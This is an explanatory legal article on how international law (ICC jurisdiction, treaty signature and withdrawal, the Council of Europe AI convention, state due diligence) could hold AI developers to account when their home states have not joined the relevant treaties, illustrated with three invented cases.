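# Holding AI developers to account when their home state has not joined the treaty

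## The courts, the treaties and the states that have not joined

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have their headquarters in the United States or China. Neither country has joined the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities, or ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. If a company in one of these countries contributes to deaths abroad, or builds a system that other countries have agreed to ban, its own government may choose to do nothing. The options open to anyone else then depend mostly on law that predates AI. This law covers how treaties bind states, which state may try whom, and how a court in one country gets hold of a person or money in another.

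A developer's *home state* is the one where it has its registered seat or headquarters; for an individual employee, it is the state of nationality. A *host state* is any other country where the developer keeps offices, data centres or staff. The *territorial state* is the country where a crime, or part of one, takes place. Suppose an American company has a research office in London, and somebody uses its model to commit a crime in Kenya. The United States is the home state, the United Kingdom a host state and Kenya the territorial state. The company's employees can have different home states. The home state of a British engineer who works in San Francisco is the United Kingdom, which matters at the ICC because the court has jurisdiction over nationals of its member states.

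### How a state joins a treaty

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and for most large treaties consent takes two steps, signature and then ratification. Where a treaty requires ratification, signature authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue the process, but it "does not establish consent to be bound", according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps the official records of several nuclear treaties. Signature does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, though how much that duty requires is a separate question.

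A state becomes bound by a treaty when it ratifies it by depositing a formal instrument of consent, usually after its parliament has approved. In the United States, the president needs the agreement of two thirds of the senators present. Many years can pass between signing and ratifying. Ukraine signed the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC, in January 2000 and ratified it in October 2024, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *States Parties*, which lists 29 states that have signed but not ratified.

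A state that never signed a treaty can still join it by accession, which South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines as a single act with the same legal effect as ratification. Japan joined the ICC this way in 2007 and Palestine in 2015. The Rome Statute closed for signature on 31 December 2000, the day the United States and Israel both signed it. The United States could still ratify, but China did not sign and can join only by accession.

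A state that has ratified or acceded to a treaty is a *party*, or member state. A state that has signed but not ratified is a *signatory*. A *non-party* is any state that the treaty does not bind, whether or not it has signed. The United States has signed the Rome Statute but not ratified it, so it is both a signatory and a non-party. News reports that a country has "signed up" to a treaty often leave unclear whether it is a party or only a signatory.

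### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Even a state that belongs to every relevant treaty may have trouble holding a foreign company to account. Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into the power to make rules, the power to judge cases under them, and the power to enforce the result by arresting people, searching premises, seizing property or collecting money. A state can make rules and judge cases about conduct abroad, but it normally cannot enforce the result there. France could make it a crime for anyone in the world to release a certain kind of model, and a court in Paris could convict an American engineer in her absence, but French police could not arrest her in California. They would need the United States to arrest her, or have to wait until she travelled. The classic authority is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state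 may not exercise its power on another's territory without a rule that permits it.

A state also needs some connection to a case before it may apply its criminal law. International law accepts four grounds:

- Territory. A state may try anyone for a crime that takes place, in whole or in part, on its soil. This is the least disputed ground, although it is not obvious where an offence takes place if a team trains a model in California, runs it on servers in Ireland and a person dies in Kenya.
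- Nationality. A state may hold its own citizens and companies to its law wherever they act. Many states also claim cases in which the victim is their national, which is more contested.
- Protection. A state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its essential interests. Counterfeiting its currency and spying on it are the usual examples.
- Universality. Any state may try a short list of crimes, among them piracy, genocide, torture and serious war crimes, with no link to the place, the suspect or the victim. In practice many states require the suspect to be present first.

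More than one state will often have a ground for jurisdiction, and no general rule decides which has priority. In cases against AI developers, states rely mostly on the first two grounds. Universality covers only crimes that nearly every state already condemns, and a breach of an AI safety rule is not one of them.

### The International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute came into force on 1 July 2002 and allows the ICC to try people for four crimes. Genocide is killing, or certain other acts, with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture or persecution that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. War crimes are serious breaches of the law of armed conflict, such as deliberate attacks on civilians. Aggression is the planning or waging of a plainly illegal war by people who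 control a state. None of these definitions mentions AI, so a prosecutor would have to show that a developer's conduct amounted to one of the four crimes.

The ICC tries only individuals, so it cannot prosecute an AI company, fine it or shut down its product. It could try the company's chief executive or one of its engineers.

The Court can act on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes when a member state's national commits them anywhere in the world, or when anyone commits them on a member state's territory (Reuters, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026). The United States objects to the territorial rule and wants the Court to try only nationals of member states. The nationality rule covers British, French and Canadian employees of American companies wherever they work, provided that what they did is one of these crimes. Narrower rules apply to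 the crime of aggression.

The Court also acts only where states are unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely, a principle called *complementarity*. A genuine investigation by the home state would therefore block an ICC case, even if that state is not a member.

A case can start in three ways:

- A member state refers a situation to the prosecutor.
- The United Nations Security Council refers one.
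- The prosecutor opens an investigation on his or her own initiative, with the judges' permission.

A Security Council referral can reach crimes that have no link to any member state of the Court, as the 2005 referral of Darfur, in Sudan, did. But the United States and China can each veto a referral, so it is hard to imagine one reaching a developer from either country against that country's wishes. The other routes are referral by a member state and an investigation opened on the prosecutor's own initiative. A non-member can also accept the Court's jurisdiction over a particular situation by declaration, without joining.

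The ICC has no police force. It depends on national authorities to carry out its warrants, as Libnanews' *CPI* (2026) notes. Members have a duty to cooperate but do not always do so. Tajikistan, then a member in good standing, failed to arrest the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, on an ICC warrant when he visited in 2025.

The member states run the ICC through the Assembly of States Parties, which meets yearly, sets the budget, elects the judges and adopts amendments. The Court's notice, *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties to be held* (2026), describes the Assembly as the ICC's "management oversight and legislative body". The Assembly moved its 2026 session from New York to The Hague, partly because US sanctions and visa restrictions threatened to keep some participants out.

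The International Criminal Court (ICC) has 125 member states, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *Rome Statute and other agreements*. That number is likely to fall, because seven have begun to leave. The Straits Times' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) lists them: Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, followed since July 2026 by Tajikistan, Chad, Venezuela and Naoero (formerly Nauru). Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries' Withdrawal from ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) dates the first three states' formal notices to June 2026.

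A withdrawal takes effect one year after the United Nations receives the notice, so Burkina Faso, for example, remains a member until 24 June 2027 (United Nations, 2026). If all seven states leave and no others join, the Court will have 118 members by the end of 2027. Some governments have reversed their decisions to leave. Hungary was due to leave on 2 June 2026 until its new prime minister, Péter Magyar, stopped the withdrawal (The Brussels Times, *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC*), and South Africa and the Gambia took back their notices in 2017.

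These withdrawals matter for AI developers because the Court has jurisdiction over American or Chinese nationals who commit crimes on a member state's territory. Once a state's withdrawal takes effect, the Court no longer has jurisdiction on that basis over later crimes there. The state remains bound by obligations that arose while it was a member.

### Where the developers' home states stand

The Framework Convention on AI is a much newer and different kind of treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe may also join. Parties must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle, and must provide for risk assessments and remedies.

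The table shows where the main developers' home states stand under both treaties. The Rome Statute dates come from the United Nations depositary's list, *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, as it stood in mid-2024 with 124 parties. Only Ukraine has joined since, so the four non-members below are still outside the treaty, and none of the three members is among the states now leaving. The AI convention dates come from the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, as of October 2026.

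| Home state | Rome Statute | Framework Convention on AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signatory (31 December 2000); declared on 6 May 2002 that it does not intend to join | Signatory (5 September 2024) |
| China | Neither | Neither |
| United Kingdom | Party (signed 30 November 1998, ratified 4 October 2001) | Signatory (5 September 2024) |
| France | Party (signed 18 July 1998, ratified 9 June 2000) | Neither in its own name; the EU signed on 5 September 2024 and ratified on 15 May 2026 |
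| Canada | Party (signed 18 December 1998, ratified 7 July 2000) | Signatory (11 February 2025) |
| Israel | Signatory (31 December 2000); declared on 28 August 2002 that it does not intend to join | Signatory (5 September 2024) |
| United Arab Emirates | Signatory (27 November 2000) | Neither |

The right-hand column makes the United States' position look better than it is. The EU is the only one to have ratified the AI convention, which is not yet in force for anyone because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. France will comply with the convention through EU law. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems in the EU market.

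Even in force, the convention would leave a lot out. According to the Council of Europe's summary, it does not apply to national defence, or to research and development unless testing may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. American ratification would therefore do very little about a military targeting system, for example. The convention does not list forbidden systems and leaves each state's authorities to decide on bans. A conference of the parties monitors it, and no court can try anyone under it.

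### Three cases

Three invented cases make the problem concrete. Each is difficult for a different reason.

In Case 1, staff of a US company supply an army with an AI targeting system and keep updating it. The army uses the system in unlawful attacks on the territory of an ICC member state. The underlying crime is familiar and its location is clear, but the staff are far removed from the attacks. A prosecutor would have to show *complicity*, which is criminal responsibility for helping someone else commit a crime, and the case would depend heavily on what the staff knew when they sent each update. The staff would also have to be arrested, and only the United States can do that while they stay in the country.

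In Case 2, a company in a non-member state releases a general-purpose model after its managers override the company's own safety findings against release. An attacker with no connection to the company then uses the model to kill 400 people in a member state. The state where they died has an obvious claim to act, but nobody at the company wanted those deaths, and most ICC crimes require intent and knowledge. A national prosecutor who can bring charges of manslaughter or gross negligence may be better placed to act than the ICC, and so may the victims' families in a civil court.

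In Case 3, a company trains a system that an AI treaty bans, but the company's home state has not joined the treaty and the system has not yet harmed anybody. The existing treaty, the Framework Convention, bans no particular system, so this case could arise only under a stricter one. There are no victims to bring a claim, and nothing has happened that resembles any of the ICC's four crimes. If the training runs entirely inside the home state, no treaty member has a territorial link to it. A host state that has joined the treaty would have such a link if the company rented computing power from a data centre there.

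## What binds a state that has not ratified

Neither the United States nor China has ratified the Rome Statute or the Framework Convention on AI, but both still have some obligations that bear on AI developers. Because these obligations bind governments, a prosecutor cannot charge an engineer with breaching one, so their main use is to put pressure on the home state.

### What signature forbids

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules for other treaties, covers the period between signing and ratifying. A signatory must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, counts seven places where the Convention relies on object and purpose, and calls article 18 perhaps the most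 celebrated. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but has long treated much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

The duty is narrow. Suppose a state signs a treaty to return a painting to another state. Burning the painting before ratification would breach article 18, but keeping it for another year would not, because a signatory does not have to start performing the treaty. Lawyers disagree about whether a breach requires bad faith or only an act that makes the treaty pointless. On either view, the duty is stronger when a treaty has one concrete aim that a single state can wreck.

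The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest model for a ban on some kind of AI system. The United States and China signed it in 1996 but have not ratified it, and it is not in force. Many international lawyers think that a test explosion by a signatory would still breach article 18. After the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, the Clinton administration assured other governments that the United States would respect its obligations as a signatory. If the home state in Case 3 had signed a treaty banning the system, the training run would arguably put that state in breach even before it ratified the treaty.

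None of this gives a court power over the signatory's nationals. The ICC's territorial and nationality rules in article 12 of the Rome Statute count only parties, and a state that has signed but not ratified is not a party. A breach of article 18 of the Vienna Convention is a wrong by one state against others, which can protest, demand that it stop, and in some circumstances retaliate. The staff in Case 1 would have no part in that dispute.

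### Taking back a signature

President Clinton had the Rome Statute signed on the last possible day but advised against sending it to the Senate until the Court met American concerns. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature, wording that closely follows article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The UN still lists the signature, with the letter in a note, although people often call this "unsigning".

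The letter ended the interim duty at a useful time for Washington. Within three months Congress had passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which restricts cooperation with the Court, and American diplomats were soon asking other governments to promise not to surrender US nationals to The Hague. Without the letter, other states could have argued that these steps breached article 18. Cyprus Mail's *Trump tells countries to quit ICC, but few follow his lead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, began a campaign to dismantle the Court "brick by brick, if necessary". This is a clear attempt to defeat the treaty's purpose, and other states would have a much stronger argument today if the United States had not given up its article 18 duty in 2002.

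Israel sent a similar letter in August 2002. Russia, which had signed in September 2000, withdrew its signature in November 2016, days after the ICC prosecutor's office described Russian control of Crimea as an occupation in a report. The Court still issued a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in March 2023 over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. It relied on a declaration by which Ukraine had accepted its jurisdiction before becoming a member. The 2024 warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, rests on Palestine's membership. In both cases, the home state's signature made no difference because the Court relied on the consent of the state where the alleged crimes took place, a practice the United States disputes.

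### The American signature on the AI convention

The United States has sent no comparable letter about the Framework Convention on AI. As of October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database showed no American renunciation or declaration. It listed signatures by 20 states and the EU.

Once the convention has its fifth ratification, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Even if four states joined the EU in ratifying before the end of December 2026, the convention could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

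In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. His speech is the nearest thing to an American statement of intent, but it did not mention the convention. The test under Article 18 is whether a state has made clear that it will not join a particular treaty, and general hostility to international regulation probably falls short of that. The United States therefore probably still owes the interim duty under this convention.

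That duty requires very little. The convention sets broad principles and lets each party choose its measures. For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures"; Norway has declared that it will do the first and Ukraine the second. Even if the United States left every AI developer unregulated, Norway could still meet its own obligations under the treaty. An American law that forbade US companies to comply with other parties' AI rules would more plausibly breach the duty. In Case 2, if the United States failed to stop the release, it would at most be failing to do something it has not yet promised to do.

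### When signature alone binds

Some treaties bind states from the day they sign. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows states to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Neither the Rome Statute nor the Framework Convention has a clause on provisional application.

The best-known example is the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector. Russia signed it in December 1994 but never ratified it. Article 45 required signatories to apply the treaty provisionally, to the extent that this did not conflict with their own constitutions, laws or regulations. After Russian authorities used tax claims to bankrupt the oil company Yukos, three companies that held most of its shares took Russia to arbitration in The Hague.

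Russia argued that its law did not allow arbitrators to decide disputes of this kind. In 2009 the tribunal held that the limitation clause applied only if a state's law barred provisional application altogether. Russian law allowed states to apply treaties provisionally, so Russia had to apply the whole treaty, including the article on arbitration. In 2014 the tribunal awarded the shareholders more than $50 billion.

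The Dutch courts took 11 more years to settle the matter. A district court annulled the awards in 2016 because it read the limitation clause article by article and found the arbitration article inconsistent with Russian law. An appeal court restored them in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the ruling on provisional application in 2021. It dismissed Russia's last challenge in October 2025, but Russia has not paid.

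Provisional application has also worked in arms control, and it worked much faster there. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and agreed to apply it provisionally. International inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the treaty entered into force for Syria.

A clause of this kind in an AI treaty could give a signature much more force, though the home state would still have to sign. The state could also stop applying the treaty by giving notice that it did not intend to join, as Russia did with the Energy Charter Treaty in 2009. That treaty continues to protect investments made before the notice for another 20 years. An AI treaty could include a similar rule, for instance to preserve inspection rights over systems that a company trained while the treaty applied.

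### Leaving the Rome Statute

Article 127 of the Rome Statute requires a state to give a year's notice before leaving the ICC, and it keeps some of the state's obligations in force afterwards. According to Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (2026), the state still owes any unpaid contributions. It must keep cooperating with investigations and proceedings that began before it left, and the Court can continue to examine matters it was already considering.

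Article 127 does not expressly cover a crime committed while a state was a member if the formal investigation starts only after the state has left. Only two states have completed a withdrawal, Burundi in October 2017 and the Philippines in March 2019, and both withdrawals led to litigation on this point.

Burundi was the easier case. The prosecutor applied under seal in September 2017 for permission to investigate, and the judges granted it before the withdrawal took effect. *A Not So Clean Break* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that the judges held that the Court could investigate and prosecute crimes from the period of membership without any time limit. Burundi also had to keep cooperating throughout the investigation and any later proceedings.

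The prosecutor moved more slowly in the Philippines. In February 2018 the prosecutor's office opened a preliminary examination of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs", to decide whether there were grounds to investigate. The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal a month later and ceased to be a member on 17 March 2019. The prosecutor did not ask for permission to investigate until 24 May 2021, according to the ICC (2023). The government argued that this was too late, but the Appeals Chamber rejected its appeal by three votes to two in 2023. The chamber did not settle the question of timing, because the government had not raised it before the lower chamber.

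Duterte's arrest in March 2025 raised the question again. His lawyers argued that article 12 requires the state to be a member when the judges authorise an investigation. De Guzman (2025) reports in *ICC affirms jurisdiction over Duterte case* that the pre-trial judges unanimously rejected this argument in October 2025. A majority of the Appeals Chamber upheld their decision in April 2026.

The majority agreed with the defence that a state must be a member when the Court exercises its jurisdiction, but article 127 makes an exception for any matter "already under consideration by the Court" before the state left. The majority held that a preliminary examination can be such a matter. Otherwise a government could escape the Court by giving notice of withdrawal as soon as the prosecutor began to look at it, and the majority thought the Philippines had done just that.

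Judge Lordkipanidze dissented. He agreed that articles 12 and 127 belong together but thought that only a formally authorised investigation counts as a matter under the Court's consideration, according to Newswav's *ICC jurisdiction over Duterte case doubted*. This reading has some merit, since the prosecutor can conduct a preliminary examination without a judge's permission. Duterte's counsel, Nicholas Kaufman, complained to GMA News that an investigation could now open even 20 years after a state leaves. According to Ochoa, the majority answered that its reading gives a "clear timeline". Kaufman is still partly right, because the majority's reading makes clear when an examination must start, but the judgment sets no date by which the prosecutor must finish it.

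Duterte's trial opened on 30 November 2026, and he pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity (AFP, *Duterte rejects crimes against humanity charges at landmark ICC trial* (2026)).

The ruling matters more now that seven states have begun to leave the Court. The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger accuse it of selective justice. Chad's foreign minister said that an American official had asked Chad on 23 July 2026 to reconsider its membership, four days before it announced its exit (The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*).

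When the prosecutor starts work could decide whether the Court can hear an AI case. Suppose the attacks in Case 1 happen in Tajikistan in the summer of 2027. Tajikistan remains a member until 20 November 2027, so the Court has jurisdiction over the crimes. But under the Duterte ruling, the prosecutor would have to open at least a preliminary examination before that date. Anyone may send the prosecutor information, and the victims' lawyers would be wise to do so within weeks. Even then, if the formal investigation began after Tajikistan left, its government could argue that it had no duty to help.

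### States that never signed

China has no interim duty under the Rome Statute or the Framework Convention, because it signed neither. The general rule, in article 34 of the Vienna Convention, is that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent. Under article 35, an outside state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts in writing. For rights, article 36 presumes that the outside state consents unless it indicates otherwise. Article 37 governs how the parties may later revoke or change these obligations and rights.

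A treaty that bans the system in Case 3 would therefore not bind a home state that stayed out, however many others joined. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still bind such a state if it also becomes customary international law, which requires widespread and consistent practice by states that believe the law obliges them to act that way.

A ban on a kind of AI system would be hard to establish as customary international law if the United States or China opposed it. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, said that the state practice supporting a customary rule must include that of the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For frontier AI, those are above all the United States and China. A state that objects persistently while a customary rule is forming can also escape it,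 although few have done so.

Older customary rules already bind both countries. The most useful one here is the no-harm rule, which originated in a dispute about a private company. In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal required Canada to pay for the damage and imposed controls on the smelter.

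The ICJ put the principle more broadly in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, ruling that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Mines in Albanian waters had killed dozens of British sailors. The court never established who laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning.

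The standard in these cases is *due diligence*. A state must take the steps a reasonable government would take given what it knows, how serious the danger is and what it is able to do. It does not have to guarantee that no harm will cross its borders. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ added that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court confirmed that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm is customary law and binds every state. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies.

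### Whether states must already regulate catastrophic AI risk

Whether these rules extend to AI is disputed. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when the harm may be irreversible. They treat this as a general principle of international law that began in environmental law and now covers any existential risk to humanity. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires a state to protect people from threats as well as refrain from killing them. If both steps hold, a government that leaves AI development unregulated is already breaking international law, even without a new treaty.

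The first difficulty is that the legal status of the precautionary principle is unsettled. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal content remains open to debate, and the United States has long resisted treating it as a binding rule. Their argument does not require a binding rule, however, because international judges have increasingly made precaution part of due diligence, including in the climate opinion. A state that must take reasonable care may therefore have to act on plausible evidence before proof is complete.

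Due diligence is harder to apply to software than to pollution. States have argued for years about whether it covers cyber operations. France and the Netherlands accept that it does. The United Kingdom has said that state practice does not yet establish such a rule, and a UN expert group listed a similar commitment in 2021 among its voluntary norms. An AI model released in California and misused in Kenya looks more like the cyber cases than like sulphur dioxide pollution. But the principle in *Corfu Channel* was never limited to the environment, and 400 deaths are a more serious injury than damaged crops.

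It is also disputed whether the right to life requires a state to protect people abroad. The main treaty on that right, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds the United States, which ratified it in 1992. China signed in 1998 but has not ratified, so it owes only the interim duty under article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in 2018 that a state must regulate companies on its territory whose activities foreseeably threaten lives abroad. The committee's interpretations are not binding, and the United States denies that the covenant applies outside its territory.

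For extinction risk, Druzin and colleagues can rely on a duty that the United States owes to people at home, because extinction would kill Americans too. The families in Case 2 cannot rely on that duty if all 400 victims died abroad.

A further problem is how likely the harm must be. Druzin and colleagues rely on general agreement that the risk of extinction is not zero, but this cannot be enough by itself, since the same is true of many technologies that nobody thinks a state must restrict. Their better evidence includes a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also cite a 2023 speech to the UN General Assembly in which Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A government that has publicly acknowledged a danger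 will find it hard to claim later that it did not know about it.

No international court has endorsed the argument. A narrower version seems much stronger. Under it, a home state must take reasonable steps to prevent harm if it knows, or should know, that a developer on its territory poses a specific and serious danger to people abroad. Even this duty would leave governments considerable discretion. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, would count in the United States' favour, and a court might find such measures sufficient.

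In Case 2, the outcome would depend on what the government knew. If the company's safety findings reached officials who then did nothing, the claim would be fairly strong. If the findings never left the company, the claimant state would have to show that a reasonable government would have required the company to report them. That argument is plausible for the most capable models, but no court has ruled on it.

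Case 3 involves no harm, which would usually defeat a claim for breach of a duty to prevent harm, but a state can breach a duty to assess risk even if no harm results. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river on its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved significant damage. By analogy, a home state might be in breach if it let a very dangerous training run go ahead without any assessment.

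### Why the International Court of Justice usually cannot decide

Even a strong claim against the United States or China would probably never reach judgment. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They can consent by agreeing to bring a particular case, by being parties to a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or by making a standing declaration that accepts its jurisdiction.

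In 1986, the United States ended its standing declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), while Nicaragua was suing it over its support for rebels there. The People's Republic of China has never made such a declaration. Both are parties to the Genocide Convention, but both made reservations to the article that sends disputes to the ICJ. The Framework Convention on AI leaves parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

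Suing a host state instead would only sometimes help. The ICJ will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state that has not consented. A claimant could therefore sue the United Kingdom over its own failure to supervise a research office in London, but could not use that case to get a ruling on American regulation. The British declaration also excludes disputes with current and former members of the Commonwealth, so Kenya could not rely on it.

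An injured state may take countermeasures without first obtaining a judgment. It may suspend obligations it owes to the state in breach, provided the response is proportionate and does not involve force. Few governments would risk this against the United States or China on a legal theory that no court has tested.

An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent. The UN General Assembly can put any legal question to the ICJ by a majority vote, and no state has a veto. Vanuatu led the campaign for a request on climate change, which the Assembly adopted in March 2023 and the Court answered in July 2025. A request on AI could ask what international law requires of states whose companies develop systems that may cause catastrophic harm abroad. The question would have to be general, because the Court may decline a request that would in effect decide a dispute between particular states without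 their consent.

An advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) would bind nobody, but it could change how governments behave. In 2019 the Court advised that the United Kingdom should end its administration of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, as rapidly as possible. Britain at first rejected the opinion, then signed a treaty in May 2025 to hand sovereignty over the islands to Mauritius. An opinion on AI could settle whether due diligence applies to model developers and what a reasonable government must require of them. National judges could draw on it in claims against governments, and other states would have firmer legal grounds for countermeasures. The Court could not order a company to withdraw a model or compensate a victim.

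## Whether the International Criminal Court may try nationals of non-member states

The Rome Statute allows the ICC to try American and Chinese nationals in some circumstances. The United States has argued since 1998 that the member states had no right to give the Court this power. The Court's judges have not accepted that argument, and most scholars reject it. But some parts of the argument are much stronger than others, and the judges have put off ruling on a few of them.

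### How the Court gains jurisdiction

Article 12 of the Statute normally requires the consent of either the state where the conduct occurred or the suspect's home state. If the Security Council refers a situation, the Court needs neither state's consent.

The territorial rule in article 12(2)(a) extends to ships and aircraft registered in a member state. The victims' nationality does not affect the Court's jurisdiction. If an American targeting system killed French aid workers in a non-member state, their French citizenship would not give the Court jurisdiction over the American staff.

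The court can have jurisdiction over a suspect who was far from the crimes. Callixte Mbarushimana was a Rwandan living in Paris, and Rwanda is not a member. The prosecutor accused him of contributing to a militia's crimes in eastern Congo, partly by running its press campaign from France. French police arrested him in 2010, and France sent him to The Hague. His lawyers argued that the case fell outside the situation Congo had referred to the court, but the judges rejected this. They later refused to send him to trial because the evidence did not show that he had contributed significantly to the crimes. An engineer who updates a targeting system from California would be in a similar position, although it is a separate question how much of a crime must take place on member territory.

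The prosecutor relied on the nationality rule in article 12(2)(b) to examine how British soldiers had treated detainees in Iraq, which is not a member of the court. She found reason to believe that soldiers had committed war crimes, but closed the examination in 2020 because she could not conclude that Britain was unwilling to prosecute them.

This rule is weak in practice when a group's leaders come from non-member states. In 2015 the prosecutor declined to examine the armed group Islamic State, mainly because its leaders were Iraqi and Syrian, although thousands of its fighters came from member states such as Tunisia and France. A prosecutor with jurisdiction over only the British and Canadian employees of an American company might make the same decision if Americans had made the important choices.

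A non-member state can accept the Court's jurisdiction by declaration under article 12(3), even after the crimes have taken place. According to the ICC, Palestine lodged a declaration on 1 January 2015 that covered alleged crimes from 13 June 2014. If the army in Case 1 had attacked a non-member instead, that country's government could still accept the Court's jurisdiction afterwards. It could not accept jurisdiction over its enemies alone, because the Court's rules extend a declaration to all the relevant crimes in the situation. The prosecutor could therefore investigate the government's own soldiers as well.

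Article 13(b) covers referrals by the Security Council, which has made only two, on Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. Both show the permanent members protecting their own people. Each resolution gave the home state exclusive jurisdiction over personnel from other non-member states who took part in operations the Council had authorised. In May 2014 thirteen of the fifteen Council members voted to refer Syria, but Russia and China vetoed the draft.

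Referrals have still produced cases against nationals of non-members. In 2025 the Court convicted a Sudanese militia leader, Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, of crimes in Darfur. On 2 November 2026 three judges ruled unanimously that the Court has jurisdiction over Osama Elmasry Njeem, whom the prosecutor accuses of murder and torture at a prison in Tripoli. According to the ICC, two of the judges relied on the 2011 referral and the third on a declaration that Libya had made under article 12(3).

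The table shows how these rules apply to the three invented cases. It does not cover whether the conduct in Case 2 would amount to one of the crimes the Court tries, which is doubtful.

| Basis for jurisdiction | Case 1: targeting system | Case 2: released model | Case 3: banned training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Available, because the attacks took place in a member state | Available, because the victims died in a member state | Not available |
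| Nationality | Available only for staff who are nationals of member states | Available only for managers who are nationals of member states | Not available |
| Declaration by a non-member | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Not available |
| Security Council referral | Available in law, but the United States can veto it | Available in law, but the United States or China can veto it | Not available |

Case 3 fails on every line because training a banned system is not one of the four crimes, and neither a declaration nor a referral can add to them. The member states could amend the Statute to make it a crime, but article 121(5) would limit who could be tried for it.

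### The American objection

At the Rome conference in 1998, the United States wanted the Court to need consent from a suspect's own state before trying them. The conference rejected this and adopted the Statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. David Scheffer, who led the American delegation, told a Senate committee six days later that exposing American troops to the Court without American consent was "contrary to the most fundamental principles of treaty law". China also voted against the Statute and objected to the territorial rule.

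Scheffer has since argued that the United States should join the Court, but the US government's position has hardened. In his 2025 executive order on sanctions, President Trump stated that neither the United States nor Israel "has ever recognized the ICC's jurisdiction". In October 2026 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that Americans "are not subject to the jurisdiction of this fake ICC", as The Western Journal's *Marco Rubio Announces Aggressive Action Against 'Rogue' International Criminal Court* (2026) reports.

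China and Russia now publicly support the objection. In a joint declaration issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their leaders and President Trump called state consent and the immunities of officials "of paramount importance" and agreed that the Court must not abuse its jurisdiction (JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue 'peace declaration' at historic summit*). The declaration does not change any law, and President Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it (IBTimes UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin*).

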